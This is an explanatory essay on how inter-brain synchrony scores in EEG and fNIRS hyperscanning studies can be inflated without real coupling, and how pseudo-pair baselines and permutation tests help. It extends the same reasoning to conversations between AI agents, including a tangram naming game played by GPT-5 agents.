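Burgess recorded the EEG of ten adults at separate times while they rested for a minute with their eyes open, rested for a minute with their eyes closed, and looked at 90 photographs of faces. Burgess then paired each adult with every other, which gave 45 pseudo-pairs, and compared each of the 28 electrodes on one head with each of the 28 on the other, for 784 possible connections per pair. None of these connections could reflect coupling because the adults had not interacted.

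In the theta band (4 to 8 hertz), the phase-locking value rose significantly from the second before a face appeared to the second after for 145 connections, nearly a fifth of the total. In the resting data, closing the eyes raised the value in the alpha band for 170 connections, or 22%, and lowered it in the theta band for 54. The values were not small either, averaging 0.51 for the theta connections in the face experiment and 0.41 for the alpha connections at rest. Circular correlation gave only five false differences at rest. Partial directed coherence also gave relatively few, most of them involving one forehead electrode.

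Changes in regularity explain the pattern. Closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm in most people. A stronger rhythm has a more predictable phase, so the difference between two people's phases is also steadier. Theta rhythms strengthen after a face appears and are stronger with the eyes open than closed, and the phase-locking value rose in both cases. Each person appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the tests may have overstated the significance of the differences. But chance is unlikely to produce so many differences in the directions these well-known effects predict.

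Burgess corrected for the number of comparisons by swapping the two conditions at random 1,000 times and recording the largest difference among all 784 connections each time. An observed difference counted as significant only if it was larger than 95% of these maximum values. If the conditions had no effect on the score, this procedure would produce a false positive in only about one analysis in twenty.

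The correction did not help because the phase-locking value really was higher with the eyes closed, and the test correctly detected the difference. It would be a mistake to interpret the higher value as coupling. Recording more people would only make the difference more statistically significant.

This is a problem for the usual hyperscanning design, which compares conditions. If people move more, look at different things or are more alert while they interact, their rhythms may change in similar ways and the score may rise without any coupling. Lodrant and colleagues therefore recommend a control task with the same sights, sounds and movements as the interaction, and advise against using rest as the control.

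### How analysis choices change the score

*Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies* (Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in circular correlation, which Burgess recommended as a replacement for the phase-locking value. The formula measures each phase from the average phase, but a rhythm that keeps going round its cycle has no meaningful average phase. A statistical test detected an uneven spread of phases in only 10 of 20,628 one-second segments of filtered EEG. The average then depends on exactly where the segment begins and ends, so moving the segment by less than 0.004 seconds can drastically change the average, and the score changes with it.

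The textbook from which the formula comes has a different version for this situation:

*r*(adjusted) = (*R*₋ − *R*₊) / (2√(Σ sin²(*φ*ₜ − *φ̄*) × Σ sin²(*ψ*ₜ − *ψ̄*))).

*R*₋ is the length of the sum of the arrows for *φ*ₜ − *ψ*ₜ, and *R*₊ is the corresponding length for *φ*ₜ + *ψ*ₜ. When the phases are spread evenly around the cycle, each sum of squared sines is about *N*/2, so the denominator is about *N*. *R*₋ divided by *N* is the phase-locking value. *R*₊ is usually small because the sum of the two phases turns at twice the speed of either rhythm, so its arrows cancel. The adjusted circular correlation is therefore almost the same as the phase-locking value.

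Zimmermann and colleagues found that the two scores had a correlation above 0.99. In simulated one-second segments with no coupling, the adjusted circular correlation was still about 0.3, so the corrected measure reports absent coupling, which circular correlation was supposed to prevent. They think Burgess got a better result because the rhythms he simulated had well-defined average phases, which real EEG lacks.

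Longer segments reduce the problem. When Zimmermann and colleagues lengthened segments from 0.1 to 20 seconds, both scores fell at first, then levelled off at about 5 seconds in simulations without coupling and at 5 to 10 seconds in real EEG. Scores for strongly coupled signals levelled off at half a second, so short segments mostly inflate the scores of pairs with little or no coupling. The recommended minimum for the alpha band is 3 seconds. But people may couple only in short bursts, and a long segment would average these together with the periods in between. In simulations of such bursts, segments about as long as a burst worked best.

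Noise can hide coupling that is present. As Zimmermann and colleagues added noise to strongly coupled signals, the score fell until it was close to that of uncoupled ones. Alpha rhythms weaken when people move, so noise affects them more. A study could therefore underestimate coupling during movement compared with rest.

The real EEG came from 18 pairs of people who moved their hands either in time with each other or separately, without seeing their partner. Synchrony did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at only one electrode position and one frequency band, so this result is weak evidence that the brains were not coupled. Pairs who moved separately still averaged about 0.23 in three-second segments, so a score above zero is little evidence of coupling by itself.

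Hakim and colleagues found that 89 of 119 fNIRS studies used wavelet coherence, which estimates coherence separately at each moment and frequency. Coherence calculated from a single point would always be 1, so the method first averages over neighbouring times and frequencies. Even then, as Lodrant and colleagues point out, unrelated signals usually show patches of high coherence. A filter with a sharp cut-off can add to these by creating oscillations that were not in the original recordings. The averaging also lets neighbouring conditions affect each other's values. At 0.02 hertz, each condition has to last more than two minutes for any of its values to be unaffected.

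Researchers must also decide which frequencies to analyse. *Addressing arbitrary choices of frequency band of interest in fNIRS hyperscanning* (Zhou, Ng and Wong, 2026) reviewed 96 studies of cooperation and found seven ways of choosing the band. In 21 of the studies, the researchers gave no reason for their choice. Studies that used versions of the same computer game analysed bands as different as 0.08 to 0.16 hertz and 0.016 to 5 hertz.

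In 20 of the 96 studies, researchers chose the band by looking in the data for frequencies at which synchrony differed between conditions. If researchers then test for the same difference in the same data, they are likely to find it. With 20 independent bands and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Zhou and colleagues looked for frequency bands that reflect brain activity by comparing ordinary fNIRS measurements with ones that reach only the scalp and skull. In all three experiments, the ordinary measurements had higher coherence at 1 to 2 hertz, among other bands. The brain's blood response is too slow to produce this difference, since it preserves only changes below about 0.3 hertz. They think the likely cause is the participants' similar heart rates. The difference appeared even when mothers and children worked separately,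 as it would if their hearts happened to beat at nearly the same rate.

### Different scores for the same negotiations

*Cross-recurrence quantification analysis captures inter-brain coupling during naturalistic negotiation* (Goldstein, Burns and colleagues, 2026) found no link between two standard synchrony scores and how well a negotiation went, but did find links with a newer method. The study used fNIRS to record 101 pairs of students. Each pair talked freely for 3 to 31 minutes and had to agree on how to divide an imaginary $100 million among five programmes against the Zika virus. The analysis covered two regions that contribute to understanding other people: the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of each side of the brain.

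Neither the correlation between the partners' signals nor wavelet coherence was significantly related to how far people moved from their initial positions, how evenly they shared that movement or how they rated the conversation afterwards. The correlation compared the partners' activity only at the same moment, so it could have missed responses that came several seconds later.

Cross-recurrence analysis compares every moment in one recording with every moment in the other. It marks a point on a grid wherever the first person's activity at time *i* resembles the second person's at time *j*. A diagonal line of marks means that both brains went through a similar sequence, possibly some seconds apart. Goldstein and colleagues kept only the marks for moments less than about 20 seconds apart and calculated three scores from them. Delay is the average time between matching moments. Balance is 1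 if the partners lead equally often and 0 if the same one always leads. Entropy measures how varied the lengths of the diagonal lines are.

Pairs with higher balance in the temporoparietal junction reported more shared understanding (*r* = 0.34). In the prefrontal region, higher balance correlated with more cooperation, more liking and more movement from initial positions (*r* = 0.25 to 0.27). Longer delays in the temporoparietal junction correlated with greater motivation (*r* = 0.31), and higher entropy in the prefrontal region correlated with more equal movement by the two partners (*r* = 0.27). Goldstein and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons within each score but not across the three scores, and four of the six results had corrected *p*-values between 0.04 and 0.05, so some may not replicate.

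These correlations suggest that the new scores contain information about the conversations, but they are weaker evidence of coupling. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted the threshold for resemblance until about 3.5% of each pair's grid had marks, so two unrelated recordings would also reach 3.5%. Their marks would on average fall equally on both sides of the diagonal, so balance would be close to 1. The marks would also be spread evenly over the 20-second range, giving an average delay of about 10 seconds. Higher balance and longer delays, which Goldstein and colleagues interpret as reciprocal influence and careful thought, could therefore also result from weaker coupling. Scores for re-paired participants would help decide between these explanations, but the study reported none.

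### Finding the zero point for AI agents

AI agents' logs can contain rhythms, though not the alpha rhythms found in brains. Suppose two coding agents on unrelated projects run their tests at steady intervals, one every 60 seconds and the other every 61. The phase-locking value between their testing cycles is 0.99 over five minutes but 0.02 over an hour.

A change of schedule can have the same effect as closing the eyes had in Burgess's experiment. If two agents work alone at an irregular pace and then join a chat in which the software gives each a turn every 30 seconds, their activity will become more regular. The phase-locking value will rise even if neither agent receives the other's messages. A researcher who compared the two conditions could find a large and significant difference that correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove.

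Measures that don't involve rhythms can also give scores above zero when there is no coupling. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas in reply to the same prompt have a similarity of about 0.7, on a scale that ends at 1. A similarity of 0.75 between two agents' messages is therefore only slightly above that baseline. Regression has a similar bias, which matters for hidden states because they contain so many numbers. If a researcher uses *p* numbers from one agent to predict one number from another, and all of them are unrelated noise, the regression will still account for about *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variance in the *n* samples used to fit it. With 100 predictors and 501 samples, that is 20%.

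Researchers should measure a score's value at zero coupling before interpreting the score. For AI agents, this means running the same models with the same prompts, schedule and recording length, but no channel between them. The analysis must also be the same, including any search for the best delay or network layer. If the score is 0.58 without a channel and 0.60 with one, the channel can account for at most the extra 0.02, and only if that difference exceeds the score's normal variation between runs.

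## Pseudo-pairs in studies of people

Many hyperscanning researchers estimate what a synchrony score would be without coupling by forming pseudo-pairs, which combine each person's recording with that of someone who did the same task in another session. They use pseudo-pairs because they cannot run the same conversation again without a channel between the partners.

### Re-pairing step by step

Suppose a study has six pairs, each with a speaker who describes a series of pictures and a listener who asks questions about them.

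1. Compute the synchrony score of each real pair and average the six scores.
2. Match each speaker with a listener from another pair in the same condition. Roles matter because two speakers would resemble each other simply by talking.
3. Align the two recordings to the events of the task. If the first picture appeared after 40 seconds in one session and after 55 in the other, those two moments have to coincide.
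4. Compute the score again in exactly the same way, including any search for the best delay, brain region or frequency band.
5. Repeat this with many different matchings and compare the results with the average for the real pairs.

Re-pairing preserves the task, the stimuli and each person's own signal, including its rhythms, noise and heartbeat. If a score is high only because everyone saw the same pictures or because alpha rhythms are regular, it will also be high in the pseudo-pairs. Re-pairing removes the effects of anything that happened only in one pair's session.

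The third step is difficult when people talk freely, because no two conversations have the same turns. In a real pair, one person usually listens while the other speaks, but in a pseudo-pair both may speak at once for minutes. The real pairs may then score differently only because they took turns. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the length of each turn in advance, but this makes the conversation less natural.

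Czeszumski, Eustergerling and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Hyperscanning* subtracting the pseudo-pairs' score from the real pairs' score, and describe the remainder as coupling due to "genuine interaction". That description would be correct only if influence between the partners were the only thing pseudo-pairs lacked.

### The arithmetic of the permutation test

There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to assign six listeners to six speakers, and one of them is the real assignment. If it makes no difference who was with whom, the real assignment is equally likely to have any rank among the 720. The *p*-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, whose average score is at least as high as the real average. If 17 other assignments score at least as high, *p* = 18/720 = 0.025. If none does, *p* = 1/720, or about 0.0014, which is the smallest value six pairs can give, however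 strongly they are coupled.

| Pairs with fixed roles | Possible assignments | Smallest possible *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0014 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.000025 |

A study with three pairs can therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold with this test. Large studies have too many possible assignments to try them all, so researchers draw a random sample. If *b* of *m* random assignments score at least as high as the real one, *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). With 500 random assignments, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.002. Drawing more assignments makes the *p*-value more precise but adds no new information about people.

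Only 265 of the 720 assignments separate every real pair, and the others keep at least one together. The permutation test needs all 720, but a baseline for subtraction should exclude real pairs, because a random assignment contains one on average. If real pairs score 0.30 and pseudo-pairs 0.24, the average over all 720 assignments is 0.25, and subtracting it would reduce the real pairs' surplus from 0.06 to 0.05.

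The test also assumes that any speaker could have been paired with any listener, which is true if the researchers paired people at random. Friends, couples, and mothers with their children may have been alike before the experiment, so a small *p*-value would show that they resemble each other more than strangers do, but not that the interaction made them alike.

### Why many pseudo-pairs are still few people

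Six speakers and six listeners form 30 pseudo-pairs but are only 12 people. A speaker with an unusually regular alpha rhythm may raise the scores of all five pseudo-pairs that include them. A test that treats the 30 scores as independent observations counts that speaker's rhythm five times. The same problem applies to Burgess's 45 pseudo-pairs, which came from ten people.

The permutation test handles the problem by keeping everyone in every comparison. Suppose the score of speaker *i* with listener *j* is

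score = *s*ᵢ + *l*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ is the speaker's usual contribution, *l*ⱼ the listener's, and *e*ᵢⱼ whatever is particular to the two together. Each of the 720 assignments includes every speaker once and every listener once, so the averages of *s* and *l* are the same in all of them. Only the average of *e* can differ, and this is the part that might contain coupling. Some scores don't add up so neatly. The phase-locking value of two independent rhythms depends on the product of their regularities, so it matters whether regular people are paired with each other. Drawing partners by lot prevents the real pairs from being systematically unusual in this way.

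Re-pairing the same people more times cannot make up for a small sample either. A researcher can compute the pseudo-pairs' average for these 12 people to many decimal places, but another 12 people might have quite a different average.

### What researchers have found with re-pairing

In *Recent Trends in Non-invasive Neural Recording Based Brain-to-Brain Synchrony Analysis*, Nazneen, Islam and colleagues (2022) reviewed 64 studies from 2011 to 2020 and report that 46 (72%) used random or shuffled pairs. The figure is uncertain because the same sentence describes these 46 as the majority of 36 studies, and the abstract refers to only "a small number" of studies with this kind of control in the analysis. They also state that only synchrony due to real interaction remains after comparison with such pairs. This claim is too strong, as is the one by Czeszumski and colleagues.

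*Why people engage in corrupt collaboration*, a study of a two-player game, shows why the choice of baseline matters. Its 40 pairs sometimes cooperated honestly and sometimes corruptly. The study measured the correlation between partners' activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the top and side of the front of the brain. The correlation averaged 0.191 during honest cooperation and 0.130 during corrupt cooperation, both significantly higher than the 0.045 measured at rest.

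The researchers then re-paired each player A with a random player B, 500 times. During honest cooperation, 95% of the re-paired averages fell between 0.043 and 0.155, so the real pairs' 0.191 was unusually high. During corrupt cooperation the range was 0.038 to 0.144, which includes the real pairs' 0.130. Players who made the same kind of choice but had no contact with each other thus had a correlation of about 0.09, twice the resting value. Someone who had compared the game only with rest would have concluded that corrupt partners' brains were coupled in this area. These results don't show that honest cooperation produces more coupling than corrupt cooperation, because the honest result passed the threshold and the corrupt one narrowly missed it. That claim would need a separate test of the difference.

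Re-pairing can be combined with other checks. *Prefrontal Inter-brain Synchronization Reflects Convergence and Divergence of Flow Dynamics* compared students in the same learning group with students from different groups. Synchrony in the medial prefrontal cortex was higher within groups for rhythms with a period of 9.3 to 13.9 seconds. The researchers also placed some light detectors only 1 centimetre from the light source to measure mainly the scalp. These shallow signals showed no significant difference, so a shared change in blood flow outside the brain is a less likely explanation for the higher synchrony.

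Some studies that record two people would benefit from pseudo-pairs but don't include them. Ghalavand, Hatami and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the Effects of Interaction with Intentional Agent and Artificial Intelligence*, used fNIRS on men who played a tennis video game against another person and against the computer. They analysed 45 recordings and compared each player's brain activity in the two games, not the similarity between the two players' brains. Of 24 combinations of position and frequency band, one differed between the human and the computer opponent, with a *p*-value of 0.0026 for oxygenated blood. Correcting for 24 tests requires a value below about 0.0021, so the difference was not significant after correction.

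A synchrony analysis of the same recordings would need a baseline, because every game alternated one minute of play with 30 seconds of rest. Two people who played the computer separately would both show a 90-second cycle. The correlation between their recordings would indicate how much synchrony the schedule alone can produce between human opponents.

### The online seminar and its 1,267 degrees of freedom

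*Inter-brain synchrony between undergraduate students during a naturalistic online seminar* (Azhari, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports an extremely large difference in synchrony between real and re-paired students. The researchers used fNIRS on pairs who sat in separate rooms and met over Zoom, and kept 23 of the 30 pairs after discarding poor recordings. Each pair watched a recorded lecture for 10 minutes, held a discussion for 20 and gave a joint presentation for 10. The synchrony score was the highest correlation between the partners' prefrontal signals at any delay of up to five seconds in either direction. The researchers used the average score of all possible re-pairings as a baseline and subtracted it from the real pairs' scores.

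Azhari and colleagues compared real pairs of students with re-paired ones in a t-test and concluded from the result, *t*(1267) = −22.945, that the synchrony came from specific interactions between partners. The negative value means that the first group in the comparison scored lower than the second, but the paper does not report which group came first or what the two averages were. The minus sign probably reflects only the order of the groups, because the average scores of 0.31 to 0.36 are supposed to be what remained after subtraction of the baseline, and they are positive. If the real pairs came first, they were less synchronized than the re-paired students, which would contradict those scores. Such a result is conceivable, and *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* (2024) asks whether being involved in an interaction might lower synchrony.

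The number in brackets, the degrees of freedom, is a bigger problem. In an ordinary two-sample t-test, it equals the number of values minus 2, so this test used 1,269 values. Comparing each of the 23 pairs with its own re-paired average would have given 22 degrees of freedom. The paper lists 969 valid channels, or about 42 per pair, so the test apparently treated measurements from different places on the same heads as independent observations.

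Measurements from one pair tend to resemble each other. If 42 values have an average correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for panels of judges gives 42 / (1 + 41 × 0.5), so they carry as much information as about 2 independent values. The 969 values would then count as about 45. The true correlation is unknown, and real partners may well have scored higher than strangers, but a *t*-value of 23 greatly exaggerates the evidence.

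Even a reliable surplus would be hard to interpret, because the corrected score was almost the same while the students watched the lecture (0.313) as while they discussed it (0.320). If conversation caused the surplus, it should have been much smaller during the lecture. The students kept their cameras on and may have affected each other a little as they watched. The recordings from different sessions may also have been poorly aligned. If two students' lectures were more than five seconds out of step, the search for the best delay could not correct for it, and the pseudo-pairs would score too low.

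The abstract also differs from the results. According to the abstract, synchrony emerged mostly during discussion and predicted both satisfaction with the group and the quality of the presentation. In the results, synchrony was highest during the presentation, and synchrony during discussion had no relation to the presentation's marks (*p* = 0.992). Students with higher synchrony during discussion were less satisfied in the brainstorming task, but the relation was not significant in the other two tasks.

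### Pairs that agreed on their own rules

A well-designed set of pseudo-pairs can separate several explanations. *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment* (Moerel and colleagues, 2025) describes an EEG experiment with 24 pairs and 16 grey patterns. The patterns varied in line thickness (thick or thin), line shape (wavy or straight), contrast (high or low) and outline (circle or square). The partners first talked and agreed on which two of these features they would use to sort the patterns into four groups of four, ignoring the other two. Every possible combination of two features was chosen by at least one pair.

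The partners then sat back to back and sorted the patterns without talking. Both saw the same pattern for a tenth of a second. The screen didn't show which key stood for which group until a second after the pattern appeared, and the assignment changed every time. Nobody could prepare a particular key press during that second, so the researchers could analyse it without contamination from such movements.

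Moerel and colleagues compared the information in two brains through tables of differences, here the 120 pairwise differences between 16 patterns. They showed the patterns in four different orders, each to six pairs of people, and re-paired only people who had seen the same order, repeating this 10,000 times. The twelve people in each group can form at most 60 pseudo-pairs, so the four groups contain at most 240 different ones, which the 10,000 rounds reused many times. The t-tests used the significance threshold for about 24 observations, so Moerel and colleagues, unlike Azhari and colleagues, did not count these repetitions as extra data.

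From 45 to 180 milliseconds after a pattern appeared, the partners' brains represented similar information, but so did the brains of re-paired people. Seeing the same pattern could therefore explain the similarity in this period. Real pairs had significantly higher scores than re-paired people from 185 to 240 milliseconds and in two later periods, the last ending at 425 milliseconds.

One possible reason is that partners used the same rules, while most re-paired people did not. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers therefore re-paired people who had independently chosen the same features. This was possible for 16 of the 24 pairs, whose 32 members formed 44 pseudo-pairs. (The paper gives the number of excluded pairs as six, but it must have been eight.) The real pairs still scored higher, from 335 to 435 milliseconds in the first half of the experiment and at times between 570 and 875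 milliseconds in the second half, so shared rules were not the whole explanation.

The partners also saw the same feedback. After each pattern, a mark on both screens turned green if both had answered correctly, orange if only one had, and red if neither had. This feedback was a shared input, but it was also a channel between the partners, because its colour depended on what each had done. They could also talk during the 19 breaks. They may have learned which patterns they both confused, or agreed on a trick for telling them apart.

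Whatever caused the surplus must have happened mainly before the measurement. The partners were not talking and could not see each other while they looked at a pattern, so it is hard to see how one could have influenced the other within a fifth of a second. The surplus is good evidence that agreeing on rules and working together had made them process the patterns more alike, but it is not evidence that they were coupled during the measurement.

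Before and after the sorting, people also did a task in which they watched the same patterns but did not need to use the groups. Real pairs did not score higher than re-paired people either time. This counts against the idea that the partners were alike from the start, or that sitting in the same room was enough to make them alike.

### Events that only the real pair shares

Everyone in a study may see the same pictures, but each session also has its own events, such as a frozen video call, a slammed door, a joke or a ten-second pause in the conversation. Both partners experience these events at the same moment. Re-pairing people across sessions breaks this match because the other sessions had no such event, or had it at another time.

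In the earlier example, two film viewers who also hear building work have a correlation of 2/3 without any coupling. If each session has its own outside noise of this kind, pseudo-pairs share only the film and have a correlation of 1/3, half that of the real pairs. A permutation test would correctly give a very small *p*-value, because the real pairing does matter. More pairs or more re-pairings would only make the result more significant.

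Unlike a slammed door, a joke usually comes from one of the partners. If A tells it and B laughs, A has influenced B, so some of the surplus reflects coupling. That coupling runs only from A to B, however, and some of the surplus may arise because both people hear the joke and the laughter. A pause is even more ambiguous, since B may have stopped because A did, or both may have run out of things to say.

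Music makes the problem especially clear, since both players hear the sound they produce together. *Brains swinging in concert*, an early EEG study of guitar duets, found synchrony between players' brains while they listened to a metronome before playing and again when they began to play. The researchers accepted that the shared sound may have contributed to this synchrony but doubted that it explained all of it, because each player's brain responded consistently to practically every beat of the metronome, while synchrony between the brains was much weaker and sometimes absent.

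But a shared sound would also produce this without coupling. If the two brains follow the beat independently, the phase-locking value between them is again the product of two numbers, which in this case measure how consistently each brain follows the beat. If both are 0.4, the value between the brains is only 0.16, which could easily be lost in noise. Synchrony between brains that is weaker than each brain's response to the beat therefore does not suggest any influence beyond the beat.

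Researchers can reduce the problem by recording what happens in each session and checking whether the surplus remains when they leave out the seconds around laughter, pauses and interruptions. This would help when the surplus comes from an outside event, such as a slammed door. But it might also remove real coupling, because partners often affect each other during the moments they share, such as a joke.

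### Mutual prediction and a shared environment

The mutual-prediction account, developed by Hamilton (2021) among others, offers a reason why interaction itself should make activity in two brains similar. As Jones and colleagues explain it, each person in an interaction acts and also predicts the partner's actions, and these predictions are usually close to what the partner does. The brain uses overlapping systems to perform an action and to predict one, so when A acts and B predicts the action, similar systems are active in both brains.

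The main evidence comes from mice. Kingsbury, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Correlated Neural Activity and Encoding of Behavior across Brains*, used miniature microscopes to record neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two mice at once. Activity in the two brains was correlated, and the correlation depended on ongoing interaction. It arose from two groups of neurons together, one responding to the mouse's own behaviour and the other to its partner's. *Rhythms of interaction* (Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues, 2026) reports that real pairs of mice were more strongly correlated than artificially combined data, especially over periods longer than a minute.

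A small model shows how two such groups of neurons can produce synchrony. Let *a* and *b* be the behaviour of mouse A and mouse B, with equal variance and no relation between them. Each brain responds to its own animal's behaviour with a weight of 1 and to the partner's with a weight of *w*:

activity in A = *a* + *w* × *b*

activity in B = *b* + *w* × *a*

The correlation between the brains is 2*w* / (1 + *w*²). It is zero if the mice ignore each other (*w* = 0) and 0.8 if *w* = 0.5, although neither animal's behaviour depends on the other's. Real brains contain much unrelated activity, so actual correlations would be lower. This counts as coupling because what one mouse does changes activity in the other's brain. But each mouse only has to notice its partner, not predict the partner's next move or adjust its own.

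If two onlookers watch both mice without acting, each onlooker has activity *w* × (*a* + *b*). The onlookers' activity is therefore perfectly correlated, although neither affects the other. When *w* = 0.5, the correlation between an onlooker and mouse A is 0.95, which is higher than the correlation between the two interacting mice. Re-pairing either onlooker with an animal from another session would reduce the correlation to zero. A real pair can therefore be more correlated than pseudo-pairs whether influence runs in both directions, in one direction or in neither.

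Holroyd (2022) raises a similar doubt about the whole field, arguing that brains may become similar because people respond to a shared environment. Holroyd also objects that researchers have no agreed definition of synchrony between brains, lack theories to guide their experiments, and have too much freedom in choosing tasks and methods. Pseudo-pairs can't settle the disagreement about causes, because real partners should score higher than re-paired people whether they predict each other or merely experienced the same session. The strength of slow synchrony in the mice doesn't favour either explanation, since Hamilton and colleagues note that slow effects can reflect either responses to a partner or a slowly changing environment.

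UCLA Health's *The brains of pairs of animals synchronize during social interaction* reports that in the mouse study, the dominant animal's behaviour contributed more to the synchrony than the subordinate's. A subordinate watching its rival closely would produce this difference, but a noise that both animals heard would not obviously do so. *Ca2+ imaging of self and other in medial prefrontal cortex*, a later study of mice that meet head-on in a tube, accepts that Kingsbury and colleagues ruled out a common outside stimulus. But it suggests that both animals may have been straining against each other at the same time, in which case their brain activity might have been similar simply because they were doing the same thing. The earlier study had used one category, "push", for both pushing and resisting, although it took some precautions against this problem.

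In people, one direct test did not support the account. *Interpersonal neural synchrony when predicting others' actions during a game of rock-paper-scissors* used fNIRS and found more synchrony when people played together than when they played alone. Asking players to explicitly predict their partner's moves did not increase synchrony. This is evidence against the idea that more prediction always means more synchrony, but the theory is mainly about predictions people make automatically while watching someone act. Rock-paper-scissors also rewards being unpredictable, so players' conscious guesses may have had little in common with what their partner's brain was doing.

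## Pseudo-pairs of AI agents

Pseudo-pairs can also help show whether AI agents pick up words from each other or describe things alike from the start. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tried this with a game psychologists use to study how partners settle on names for things.

### A game with nameless shapes

Tangrams are figures built from simple geometric shapes. Many look vaguely like a person or an animal, but they have no fixed names. One player, the informant, sees a board of 20 pieces with one of them highlighted and describes it. The other, the guesser, sees the same board without the highlight and has to find the piece. A correct guess earns a point, and the players swap roles. A wrong guess loses two points, and the round continues.

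The same pieces come up repeatedly, so partners can build on earlier descriptions. A pair might start with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and end with "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners about how to refer to something. Another pair may settle on a different name for the same piece, so a pact should not show up after re-pairing. Many AI studies call such an agreement a convention, although that word more often means the usage of a whole community.

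The human data came from 42 pairs who had played 3,288 rounds by voice for an earlier project. Wang and colleagues added 45 pairs of agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5, which played 905 rounds in writing. The agents kept a full record of earlier messages and images. They couldn't click on a piece, so each piece had a two-letter label that the guesser gave to the program. The rules forbade the agents to mention labels to each other, and the program ended a session as soon as one did, which happened in all 45 sessions.

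When a piece came up for the second time, people shortened their descriptions much more than agents did. The informant's average word count fell from 29.0 to 15.3 for people and from 71.7 to 69.1 for agents. Wang and colleagues also found that agents failed more often in later rounds. The failed rounds are probably those in which an agent mentioned a label, which are by design the last rounds of their sessions. There were 45 failed rounds, exactly as many as there were sessions. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the later failures to agents not benefiting from shared history.

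### How the researchers matched rounds

Each pseudo-pair combined rounds from two different real pairs. Wang and colleagues matched the rounds on four things:

- **Target.** Both rounds had to concern the same piece. For people, the same outline was enough, even if the colour or size differed.
- **Position.** The rounds could be at most two places apart in their sessions, so that both pairs had had similar practice.
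- **Turns.** The rounds had similar numbers of turns where possible.
- **Success.** Both rounds succeeded or both failed, again where possible.

This produced 20 agent pseudo-pairs with 238 rounds and 21 human pseudo-pairs with 204 rounds. Both members of a pseudo-pair had played the game, but not with each other.

To measure shared wording, Wang and colleagues searched for words and phrases that both partners used. They dropped very common words and grouped close variants, so that "angular shape" and "angled form" counted as one. They then calculated the proportion of turns that contained at least one shared wording.

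In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained shared wording. Such turns were rare in human pseudo-pairs, and 13 of the 21 pseudo-pairs had none. The odds of such a turn (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs. Among agents, the average share of such turns was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-pairs. The odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.61, which includes 1, the value for no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents succeeded without forming conceptual pacts.

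### How firm the numbers are

The reported intervals are too narrow. For people, the interval for the ratio is 6.51 to 7.20, but the human pseudo-pairs contain only 945 turns. Even in the best case, that many turns could not give an interval narrower than about 6 to 8. The human difference is large enough that this matters little, and it also held up in a permutation test that kept whole pairs together.

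It matters more for the agents. About nine of the 508 turns in their pseudo-pairs (1.8%) had no shared wording. A rough calculation from the two averages gives an odds ratio of 0.84, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.7. The data therefore don't show whether real pairs or pseudo-pairs shared wording more often, though they make a ratio as large as the human one unlikely.

The design probably exaggerates the contrast between people and agents, because real human pairs played 78 rounds on average, while human pseudo-pairs have only about 10. A longer session gives a word used by one partner more chances to turn up in the other's speech. The corresponding figures for agents are 20 and 12, so session length should affect their comparison less.

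The images also differed between the agent and human data. All 45 agent pairs saw boards from a single human session, starting at different points, and their pseudo-pairs always matched the exact piece. A human pseudo-pair might combine descriptions of an orange piece and a green one, and so lose the colour words that two strangers describing the same piece would share. Still, shared wording in real human pairs rose from about 10% of turns in the first few rounds to more than 30% by round 30, as expected if the partners were building up pacts.

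### When a score has no room to rise

The agents' score was already close to its maximum of 1 in the pseudo-pairs. This ceiling effect comes mostly from message length. Agents averaged about 59 tokens per turn and people about 7.

Suppose each word in a turn has a probability *q* of belonging to a shared wording, independently of the others. A turn of *n* words then contains at least one shared wording with probability

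1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 6%, the score is 35% for a turn of 7 words and 97% for a turn of 59. If the partners then pick up each other's words and *q* doubles to 12%, the score for short turns rises to 59%, which would be easy to notice, while the score for long turns rises only to just under 100%. An agent could switch from "fork" to its partner's word "crown" without changing the score, because both agents had already written "lime-green".

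Researchers could use a measure that leaves more room for change, such as counting shared wordings per hundred words or comparing only the noun that each agent chooses for a piece. Wang and colleagues did measure the shared wording in each round as a fraction of the amount in the pair's busiest round. Real agent pairs scored somewhat higher than pseudo-pairs in the middle rounds. The researchers interpret this difference as a marginal contribution from shared history, but some of it may arise because the pseudo-pairs were shorter.

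Message length can also reverse a comparison. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) examined dialogues in which 16 language models had replaced one of two human speakers, and measured how often a model's reply reused grammatical patterns from the previous turn. The odds of reuse were 1.56 times as high for models trained to follow instructions as for the same models without that training. But the trained models' replies contained more grammatical patterns of every kind, so they also overlapped more with unrelated turns. When replies with equal numbers of patterns were compared, the odds ratio fell to 0.60.

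Very short messages cause the opposite problem, a floor effect. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) examined comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and compared each comment's vocabulary with the post above it and with ten random posts. It found that 65% of comments shared no distinctive words with their own post, and it describes much of the activity as only an appearance of discussion. But half of the comments had 22 tokens or fewer, so many could respond to a post without repeating any of its words. Of the comments that shared no distinctive words with their own post, 29% were still noticeably closer in meaning to it than to random posts.

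### "No coupling detected" and "no coupling"

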